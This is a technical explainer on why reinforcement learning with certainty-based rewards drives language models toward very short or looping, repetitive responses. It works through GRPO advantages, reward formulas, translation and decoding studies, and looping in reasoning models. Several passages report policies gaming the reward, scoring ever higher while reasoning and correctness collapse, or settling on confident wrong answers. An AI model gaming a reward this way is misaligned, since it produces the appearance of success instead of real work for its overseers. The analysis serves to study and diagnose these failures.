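# Repetition and length collapse when language models are rewarded for low entropy

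## Rewarding a language model for being certain

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score normally comes from an outside check, such as whether a math answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. Since 2025, several research groups have tried computing the score from the model's own probabilities instead. These methods reward low entropy, giving the highest scores to the responses the model wrote with the least uncertainty.

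Rewarding a language model for certainty often raises its accuracy for a time and then damages it. Responses can shrink until they contain no reasoning, or fill with repeated, highly predictable text, while the reward keeps rising. The way the reward combines certainty across tokens partly explains this. Multiplying certainty over the whole response favours short responses. Averaging it removes that bias but still gives predictable text a high reward. Training with averaged rewards has also ended in very short responses, so other causes must contribute.

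### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, meaning the rule that supplies these probabilities, and a complete response sampled during training is called a rollout.

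Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $p$ over tokens $v$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the likely token contributes 0.010 to the entropy and the unlikely one 0.046, for a total of 0.056. The entropy would be 0.693, the maximum for two options, if both probabilities were 0.5, and zero if one token were certain. In this literature, "confidence" usually just means low entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a method called RENT, defines the model's confidence as negative entropy and uses it directly as the reward.

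### Why anyone would reward certainty

Correct answers are expensive to collect, and for some tasks nobody has them. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect this shortage to worsen as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. In programming, answers are checked by running tests, but Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that comprehensive test suites are rare and that running them requires an isolated environment. An intrinsic reward is computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities, so it needs neither correct answers nor tests.

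Rewarding certainty does assume that confidence goes with correctness. Some evidence supports this at the start of training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. Before training, right responses generally scored higher. After reinforcement learning with correct answers, both scored higher than before, and the gap between them had narrowed. A certainty reward depends on that gap and contains nothing that would widen it again.

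*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) raises the same worry about a related method, which rewards a response when many other responses to the same prompt mean the same thing. A model could exploit this reward by settling on a confident wrong answer without careful reasoning. As a precaution, the paper proposes discarding prompts whose responses disagree too much or too little.

### One update of GRPO

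Most of the studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One exception is EM-RL, an early entropy-reward method. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), EM-RL uses the older REINFORCE algorithm but, like GRPO, samples several responses per prompt.

For each prompt, GRPO has the policy write a group of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; the default is 8 for He and colleagues and 16 in the code study by Jin and colleagues. Each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, which the algorithm turns into an advantage:

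$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four rollouts have average entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, their rewards are the negatives of those numbers. The mean reward is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.187, so the advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the first two rollouts more likely and those of the last one less likely. The third rollout has no effect. The reward doesn't depend on correctness, so even if all four answers are wrong, the update makes the most certain one more likely.

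The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With a certainty reward, the same division magnifies trivial differences in entropy. Four rollouts with entropies of 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.007 have exactly the advantages computed above, although the model is almost certain of every token in all of them.

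The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big]-\beta K_{i,t}\Big\}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts, $T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.6 brings no further gain. The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started from. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight $\beta$ of 0.04. Both of the 2026 comparisons leave it out by default.

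The factor $1/T_i$ is part of the update, though it is easy to confuse with averaging in the reward. It sets the weight of each token in a long rollout, and it is present whether or not the reward itself accounts for length.

### Five ways to score certainty

Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a response, $p_t$ the policy's distribution at position $t$, $y_t$ the token sampled there, and $V$ the vocabulary size. The last two columns give the value for a one-token response from a two-token vocabulary when the policy sampled the more likely token, or either token if both were equally likely.

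| Reward | Formula | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | −0.056 | −0.693 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | −0.010 | −0.693 |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{KL}(U\parallel p_t)$ | 1.61 | 0 |
| Probability disparity | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big[p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big]$ | 0.98 | 0 |

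In the fourth row, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In the fifth row, $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens. Jin and colleagues average the gap between these two probabilities over the whole response. He and colleagues credit this measure to a method called RLSF and give a version that covers only the tokens of the final answer.

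All five rise as the distribution sharpens, but they respond to different things. The trajectory-level reward depends on which token is sampled. In the 0.99/0.01 case, it is −0.010 for the likely token and −4.605 for the unlikely one. Weighted by the tokens' probabilities, these average to −0.056, which is the token-level reward regardless of which token is sampled. Self-certainty gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, however improbable. If the unlikely token's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the token-level reward rises only from −0.056 to −0.001, close to its maximum of zero, while self-certainty, which has no maximum, rises from 1.61 to 3.91.

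The probability reward is the only one of the five that doesn't use an average. It is the product of the token probabilities, so a response whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.36. The trajectory-level reward is the logarithm of that product, −1.02, divided by the number of tokens, which gives −0.34. Adding tokens can never raise the probability reward, but it can raise the trajectory-level reward because that is an average.

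"Trajectory-level entropy" is a misleading name, because the quantity is the log-probability of one response. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) gives the formula for entropy over whole responses, which runs over every output $o$ the model could produce for a prompt $q$:

$$H_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{o}\pi(o \mid q)\log\pi(o \mid q),$$

with $\pi(o \mid q)$ the probability of the whole output. The summed log-probability of a sampled response equals $-H_{\text{seq}}$ on average. Once each response's sum is divided by its own length, that equality no longer holds.

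The signs need care, because both 2026 comparisons contain slips in their printed expansions. From the definition of the divergence,

$$D_{KL}(U\parallel p_t)=\sum_v \frac{1}{V}\log\frac{1/V}{p_t(v)} = -\log V-\frac{1}{V}\sum_v\log p_t(v).$$

Jin and colleagues print the self-certainty formula with both signs reversed. This would give −1.61 in the 0.99/0.01 case, but a divergence is never negative. The self-certainty values they report from training are positive, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. He and colleagues print the expansion correctly in one place and with $+\log V$ in another. This error wouldn't affect training, because a constant added to every reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Their expansion of the token-level entropy reward also has an extra minus sign, which would matter if anyone implemented it. An even split would earn +0.693 and a near-certain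 choice +0.056, so the model would be rewarded for uncertainty. The surrounding text describes the intended reward, which favors certainty.

### Entropy bonuses, and entropy that falls without a reward

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, researchers usually reward high entropy. They add an entropy bonus because a policy that becomes certain too early stops trying alternatives. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), on automated theorem proving, describes the purpose as discouraging overconfidence. In language-model training, the bonus is a term $+\alpha H$ in the GRPO objective, with a small positive $\alpha$ such as 0.001. Jin, Gao and colleagues also tested a negative coefficient, −0.001, as a contrast. This penalizes entropy but keeps the reward for correct answers, so it differs from an experiment in which certainty is the only reward.

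Entropy also falls in ordinary training that rewards correct answers, even though the reward doesn't include entropy. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of the other tokens. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so they get most of these increases and the distribution narrows. Negative advantages have the opposite effect. In the entropy study by Jin and colleagues, a model trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages finished with an entropy of 0.015, while one trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages finished at 0.88.

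Their standard runs show that low entropy proves little. Entropy started near 0.37 and fell to 0.12 with one update per batch and to 0.018 with four. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 44.1% and 45.0%, respectively. Another run used an adjustable bonus to keep entropy near its starting level and reached 45.4%, so the fall in entropy in the standard runs was evidently not necessary for the gains.

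### What counts as collapse

Length collapse means that training makes responses so short that the reasoning is lost. The basic measure is mean response length in tokens. A shorter response may just be more efficient, so length should be reported with accuracy and preferably some count of the reasoning itself. The code study by Jin and colleagues tracks the number of "thinking and reasoning" tokens for this purpose.

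Repetition collapse means that training drives responses towards repeated, highly predictable text. Establishing it requires looking for repeats in the responses. The same code study plots a repetition ratio. Another measure, n-gram diversity, is based on the share of distinct runs of $n$ tokens among all such runs. For example, a phrase of four different tokens repeated 25 times makes a text of 100 tokens with 99 adjacent pairs, only four of them distinct, which gives a share of 0.04. Longer texts reuse common phrases anyway, so the comparison is fairest between texts of similar length. SelfBLEU scores the overlap between each response and the others, so a model that gives the same sensible solution every time will score high even if no response repeats itself internally.

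In maximum-length collapse, responses run to the token limit with entropy near zero, so the length and entropy curves together identify it. In the code study, the limit was 8,192 tokens, and training runs of this type ended with responses of roughly 8,000 to 8,180 tokens. Such responses are probably repetitive, because few other kinds of text stay that predictable for that long. But a model that counted upwards from one would also fill the limit with almost no entropy, and it would seldom repeat a long sequence of tokens.

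The entropy curve or the length curve alone is even weaker evidence of repetition. A response may be long because the problem is hard. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that most tokens in written reasoning normally have low entropy and only a small fraction have high entropy. It attributes this pattern to what models learn in pretraining and to the demands of fluent language. This matters for the claim by He and colleagues that both the token-level and the trajectory-level entropy reward cause repetition collapse. The measures they list for that comparison are label accuracy (whether the response with the highest reward is correct), entropy and mean response length, and none of these counts repeated text.

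## Decoding experiments: the most probable text is often empty or repetitive

Training on a certainty reward moves a model towards text to which it already assigns high probability. Researchers had examined such text years earlier by searching for it in fixed models, without reward training. Translation studies from 2018 and 2019 found that a model's most probable output was often empty. Studies of open-ended writing from 2019 and 2022 found that highly probable text tends to be repetitive.

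Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every position. This can miss the most probable text, because a likely first token may lead only to unlikely continuations. Beam search keeps several partial texts instead of one. With a beam of 10, it extends the ten most probable partial texts by every possible token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until the best one is complete.

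### Translation models that preferred to write nothing

In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translation quality peaks at a beam of 10. Wider beams examine more candidates, but they produce translations that are worse and too short. Quality was measured with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds the most probable translation, so they could tell whether the search or the model was at fault. Checking every candidate is impossible, but the search can rule out many without completing them, because each added token lowers a translation's total log-probability. If beam search has found a complete translation with a total of −12, the exact search can abandon any partial translation that falls below −12. Each better translation it finds raises that threshold.

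They ran the search on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

| Search | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was the end-of-sentence token alone. Beam search produced good translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one. With a larger and better model, the empty output still scored highest for 25.8% of sentences, and with two models of other architectures it did so for 41.2% and 47.7%. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty translation almost always scored highest. Banning very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to exceed a quarter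 of the source length, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, explained how an empty translation can be the most probable one. In their example, the source sentence means "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", and the empty translation has a natural log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 0.00004. Stopping immediately is therefore very unlikely, but a 20-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.6 scores even lower, at −10.2. A longer translation is more probable than the empty one only if its total log-probability stays above −10.1. In the example, the correct translation had fallen below that by the third token.

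Greedy decoding avoids the empty translation because 621 other options rank above it at the first step, but a wide beam can keep it. On Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut BLEU from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty.

### Length normalisation in beam search

Translation researchers already had several corrections for this bias. If $s$ is the total log-probability of a translation and $m$ its length, the three that Murray and Chiang describe replace $s$ with

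$$\frac{s}{m},\qquad s\Big/\frac{(5+m)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad s+\gamma m.$$

The first is length normalisation, which gives the same quantity as the trajectory-level entropy reward. The second, from Google's translation system, has no effect when $\alpha$ is 0 and is close to dividing by length when $\alpha$ is 1. The third adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ for each word.

Murray and Chiang tested length normalisation and the word reward. With a beam of 1,000, length normalisation raised BLEU from 3.7 to 25.3, and the word reward raised it to 25.7. Both brought the average length to 1.02 times the reference length. But the word reward needed tuning for each system and beam size. Its best value on the Russian–English system was 0.716 with a beam of 10 and 0.562 with a beam of 1,000, while a French–English system with a beam of 10 needed 1.20.

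Stahlberg and Byrne also ran their exact search with length normalisation. Adding a token can raise the average log-probability, so the search needed a separate threshold for each length and took much longer. They report results for only 48.3% of the test set. On those sentences, normalisation raised the exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4 and its length ratio from 0.74 to 1.03. Plain beam search with a beam size of 10 did slightly better, at 37.0 BLEU. These were probably the easier sentences, since the same beam search scored 30.3 on the full test set.

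This result supports averaging as a way to prevent short outputs, but it provides little evidence about repetition. The search covered a limited range of lengths (Stahlberg and Byrne give the example of zero to 1.2 times the source length), so it couldn't find a long repetitive output even if the model gave it a better average score.

### Repetition in open-ended writing

Story and article writing has no such limit. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a language model from that year, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. They also reported perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. The third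 column below converts perplexity back to that average, which is approximately the trajectory-level reward each kind of text would earn.

| Text | Perplexity | Average log-probability | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam of 16 | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | −2.33 | 0.66% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |

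An averaged reward would therefore score the greedy text far above human writing, even though nearly three quarters of the greedy text is repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly includes tokens to which a model assigns low probability.

Beam search looked less repetitive than greedy decoding partly because wider beams produced shorter passages. On one prompt, about a herd of unicorns, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university until the end of the text when the beam width was 32. With a width of 64 or more, it stopped immediately after the prompt. A fixed model can therefore produce either repetitive or empty text, depending on how thoroughly the search looks for probable text.

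Holtzman and colleagues also found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, became more probable with each repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect on a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a generator of random words, repeated every sentence 100 times and fed the result to the model. They then compared each token's probability in a repeated copy with its probability in the original sentence. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the second "oranges" with the first.

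After one repeat, more than 90% of the tokens had become more probable, whatever the source of the sentence. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding writes such sentences, which helps explain why it is so prone to loops. Xu and colleagues supplied the repeated text themselves, so the increase must come from the context and not from how the decoder chose its tokens.

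### How copying makes the next token nearly certain

The leading explanation for repetition involves attention heads, the components of a language model that use earlier tokens to adjust the next prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue patterns already present in the text. For example, after "I love oranges. I love", an induction head makes "oranges" more likely to come next.

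1. The head finds the earlier "love" and attends to the token that followed it, "oranges".
2. It raises the score of "oranges" as the next token. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities.
3. The model converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding 3 to a logit multiplies that token's odds by about 20.
4. Once "oranges" is in the text, the same process favours the full stop, and then the whole sentence again.
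5. Every completed copy gives the head another matching example to attend to.

Suppose "oranges" starts with a probability of 0.1 and each repeat adds 3 to its logit. Its probability rises to 0.69, then 0.978, then 0.999. Its log-probability rises from −2.30 to −0.001, close to the maximum of zero. In real models, the increases needn't be equal, and Xu and colleagues found that they eventually stop.

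A standard test for induction heads uses a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact repeat, which a model can predict only by copying from the first half. With sequences of 128 tokens, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, and the models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is good evidence that these heads cause verbatim copying, but it doesn't show that they cause every loop.

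The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that directly links induction heads to repetition loops. When these heads dominate the logits, the other heads have little influence and next-token entropy collapses. The survey also reports that *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found two separate mechanisms that sustain repetition, so induction heads are probably only part of the explanation.

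Another line of research attributes repetition to the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models repeat themselves more when their training data contains more repetition. Blocking attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced this repetition. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), nobody has yet compared the two accounts across a broad set of independently trained models.

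The two accounts may well be compatible. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small models to write out walks through a graph that sometimes returned to their start. Making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop was enough to make the trained model more likely to go back to the start the longer it had been looping, with the probability approaching 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

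### Looping in reasoning models

These loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each temperature and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

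All nine models looped under greedy decoding. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but its teacher model, QwQ-32B, did so in only 4%. Most models looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones. These rates depend on how a loop is defined. Counting any run of 10 tokens that appears 10 times raises QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%. The researchers read responses that only this looser definition had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula that the model had good reason to reuse.

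They attribute much of the looping to steps the model failed to learn. Suppose that at some point the training text continues with a useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model hasn't learned which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact still has a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time the same situation comes up.

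*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long division and logic puzzles. At temperature 0.6, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped on 62% of them. Two closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5% with reasoning switched on. Repeated digits were common in every type of model, but repeated sentences occurred mainly in reasoning models.

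Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's results differ by model family. In the family that both studies tested, looping fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stayed between 27% and 31%. Larger models seem to loop less in some families, but how a model was trained may matter more.

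Their measurements also show that before the model starts repeating sentences, it writes many high-entropy tokens, such as "But" and "Wait", and returns to the same ideas in different words. A check for repeated phrases would miss this stage. Once verbatim repetition begins, entropy drops towards zero.

### What temperature changes

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=1$, it uses the model's own probabilities, and as $T$ approaches zero it becomes greedy decoding.

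Suppose a loop is 100 tokens long and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.999, with the remaining 0.001 on a single alternative. At temperature 1, the chance of leaving the loop during one pass is about 10%. At temperature 0.5, it is about 0.01%.

Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy*, give a more general argument. For a random source whose statistics don't change over time, the typical wait before a passage of $n$ tokens recurs is about $2^{nH}$ tokens, where $H$ is the entropy per token in bits. Halving the entropy from 1 bit to 0.5 cuts the wait for a 20-token passage from about a million tokens to about a thousand. They also prove that, of all the ways to sample text with a required average log-probability, temperature sampling preserves the most entropy, but a stricter requirement still leaves less of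 it. The formula is only a rough guide for real models, whose statistics change because repetition makes further repetition more likely.

Higher temperatures reduced looping in the experiments on reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared, but they call raising the temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. In their graph task at temperature 1, the trained model needed 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6. Duan and colleagues still found loops of repeated digits at temperature 1, even with a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

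### Searching a model is different from training it

A search can find an output that the model would almost never write, but training with GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. An empty response with probability 0.00004, as in Murray and Chiang's example, would appear in about one in 3,000 groups of eight rollouts. If training does lead to empty responses, it probably does so gradually, by favouring the shorter of the ordinary responses that the policy samples.

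Training also changes the probabilities that determine the reward. In a fixed model, a loop scores well only because the repeated text makes its own continuation predictable. Training can make any text nearly certain, including a stock sentence with no repetition. The decoding experiments therefore show which text scores well before training, but they don't show which text the policy will end up producing.

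The searches also maximised the probability of the chosen tokens, which corresponds to the probability and trajectory-level rewards. None of them optimised for low token-level entropy or high self-certainty, but Duan and colleagues measured near-zero entropy inside loops, which suggests that looping text would score well on both.

Pipis and colleagues come closest to comparing looping before and after reinforcement learning. Under greedy decoding, Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses, and a version with a little additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to make looping much worse, so a large increase under a certainty reward would need an explanation specific to that reward or to how the training used it.

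## Formal analysis: what summing and averaging reward

Summing token scores can rank the same responses in the opposite order from averaging them. The formulas show which changes to a response would increase its reward.

### One example scored two ways

As an invented example, suppose a policy can respond to a maths question in three ways. The short answer has 5 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1.0. The solution has 100 tokens, each at −0.5. The padded response is the solution followed by 900 repeated tokens, each at −0.01, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. Real loops reach such values because repetition makes the next token predictable.

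| Response | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 | −5 | −1.0 |
| Solution | 100 | −50 | −0.5 |
| Padded response | 1,000 | −59 | −0.059 |

The short answer has the highest summed reward, although its tokens have the highest average entropy in the table. The padded response has the highest average reward, and the solution ranks second on both measures.

An obvious compromise is to divide the sum by the length raised to a power $a$, where $a=0$ gives the sum and $a=1$ the average. The solution beats the short answer only if

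$$\frac{50}{100^a} < \frac{5}{5^a},\quad\text{so}\quad 20^a > 10 \quad\text{and}\quad a > 0.77.$$

It beats the padded response only if

$$\frac{50}{100^a} < \frac{59}{1000^a},\quad\text{so}\quad 10^a < 1.18 \quad\text{and}\quad a < 0.07.$$

No value of $a$ meets both conditions. The short answer wins when $a$ is below about 0.47, and the padded response wins above that. The fixed bonus per word that Murray and Chiang tuned for translation also fails here, because the solution would need a bonus above 0.47 per token to beat the short answer and below 0.01 to beat the padded response.

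### When adding or cutting tokens pays

Let $m$ be the average score of a response with $T$ tokens. Adding one token with score $s$ changes the average to

$$\frac{Tm+s}{T+1} = m + \frac{s-m}{T+1}.$$

Adding a token with log-probability $s$ raises the average exactly when $s$ is greater than the current average $m$. One repeated token at −0.01 raises the solution's average from −0.5 to −0.495, while a token at −0.6 lowers it to −0.501. The sum of log-probabilities changes by $s$, which is never positive.

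For intermediate powers, an extra token raises the score of a long response if its log-probability is above roughly $a$ times the current average. With $a=0.5$, the threshold for the solution is −0.25. The first repeated tokens, at −0.01, exceed the threshold for any $a$ above about 0.02, so only a reward very close to the plain sum would discourage them.

Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length but doesn't reward length. Adding 100 repeated tokens to the solution raises its average to −0.255, and adding 900 raises it to −0.059. Extending the response to 8,192 tokens, the limit in the code study by Jin and colleagues, raises it to −0.016. The average can't reach −0.01 because it still includes the solution's uncertain tokens. A single-token response at −0.01 would score higher than any of these. Very short and very long responses can therefore both score close to the maximum if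 the model is nearly certain of every token.

Cutting works the same way in reverse. If $k$ tokens with an average score of $b$ disappear, the new average is

$$m + \frac{k(m-b)}{T-k},$$

which is higher than $m$ whenever the removed part was less certain than the response as a whole. Suppose the solution's 100 tokens consist of 20 at −1.5, where the model chooses between approaches, and 80 routine ones at −0.25. The average is −0.5. Without the 20 uncertain tokens, it is −0.25. Those tokens may well contain the decisions on which the solution depends.

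This calculation assumes that the remaining tokens keep their probabilities, but a model that skips the reasoning may assign them lower ones. If the 80 remaining tokens dropped to −0.6 each, the cut would lower the reward. However, training can also lead a policy to assign very high probability to an answer without reasoning towards it. Jin and colleagues did observe length collapse with averaged rewards.

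The rules for adding and cutting apply to every averaged reward, where $s$ is whatever the reward measures at each position. The effect of summing depends on the sign of the scores. Log-probabilities and negative entropies are never above zero, so their sums favour short responses. Self-certainty and probability disparity are never below zero, so their sums would favour long ones. At a self-certainty of 1.61 per token, 5 tokens would add up to about 8 and 100 tokens to 161. The two 2026 comparisons both average these measures, so they don't have this problem.

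### Reward for a response with no answer

Jin and colleagues write all four of the rewards they test in one form:

$$r(x,y)=f\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(p_t,y_t)\Big).$$

Here $g$ is the score at one position and $f$ is a transformation of the average, which is the identity in all four cases. The formula has no term for giving an answer or for finishing the response. If the sampler stops a response at the token limit, the reward is the average over the tokens generated up to that point. A response that loops until the limit without giving an answer can therefore receive as much reward as any finished response, or more.

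Finishing can even lower the reward. Inside a loop, the repeated text takes up almost all the probability, leaving little for the end-of-sequence token. If that token had a probability of 0.0001, its log-probability would be −9.2, and sampling it would lower the padded response's average from −0.059 to −0.068. A response that reaches the limit avoids this penalty. The penalty arises only under the trajectory-level reward, because it is the only averaged reward that depends on the sampled token.

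Rewards for correct answers treat truncation very differently. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, and by default it also penalizes truncated responses. Its experiments showed that this default could penalize sound reasoning merely for being long. A gentler version deducts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then increases the deduction steadily to 1 at 20,480.

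Two intrinsic rewards are partial exceptions. The RLSF version of probability disparity covers only the final answer, so it has nothing to score in a response without one. Majority voting also requires a final answer, because it gives a reward of 1 to responses whose final answer is the most common among the rollouts for that prompt, and 0 to the rest.

### How one loop gets reinforced

Suppose $N-1$ of the $N$ rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward $r$, and one loops and earns $r+\delta$. The group mean is $r+\delta/N$. The loop lies $\delta(N-1)/N$ above it and every other rollout lies $\delta/N$ below it, so the standard deviation is

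$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\Big[\frac{\delta^2(N-1)^2}{N^2}+(N-1)\frac{\delta^2}{N^2}\Big]} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{N-1}}{N}.$$

Dividing the loop's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives its advantage:

$$A_{\text{loop}} = \frac{\delta(N-1)/N}{\delta\sqrt{N-1}/N} = \sqrt{N-1}.$$

The gap $\delta$ cancels, so the advantage depends only on the number of rollouts. With the 8 rollouts that He and colleagues use, the advantage is 2.65 and the other rollouts each get −0.38. With the 16 in the code study, the values are 3.87 and −0.26. One padded response grouped with seven copies of the solution has a gap of 0.441 and an advantage of 2.65. A gap of 0.001 would give the same advantage, and no rollout in a group of eight can have a larger one.

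These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation, which divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$, gives 2.47 and 3.75. Software commonly adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a gap far smaller than that constant has little effect.

In real groups, the ordinary rollouts have different rewards, which reduces the loop's advantage somewhat. If seven ordinary rollouts had average rewards spaced evenly from −0.35 to −0.65 and a loop had an average of −0.059, the loop's advantage would be 2.23.

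This can matter even when loops are rare. Both 2026 comparisons use batches of 64 prompts, or 512 rollouts with groups of 8 and 1,024 with groups of 16. If 1% of rollouts looped, a batch would contain about 5 or 10 loops. A group of 8 would have a 7.7% chance of containing a loop, and a group of 16 would have a 14.9% chance. Larger groups are thus more likely to contain a loop, and they also give a lone loop a larger advantage.

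If $k$ of the $N$ rollouts loop and all loops earn the same reward, each loop has an advantage of $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$. In a group of 8, that is 1.73 with two loops and 1 with four. Each loop's advantage shrinks as more rollouts loop, but their total grows from 2.65 with one loop to 4 with four, then declines, so reinforcement is strongest when half the group loops. When all eight loop, the advantage is zero only if their rewards are exactly equal.

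The update changes some of the loop's tokens more than others. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. For a repeated token at 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. If the policy had a 5% chance of continuing after the solution instead of stopping, the gradient at that point would be 0.95. The update therefore mainly makes the policy more likely to enter the loop, and it also reinforces the uncertain tokens of the solution.

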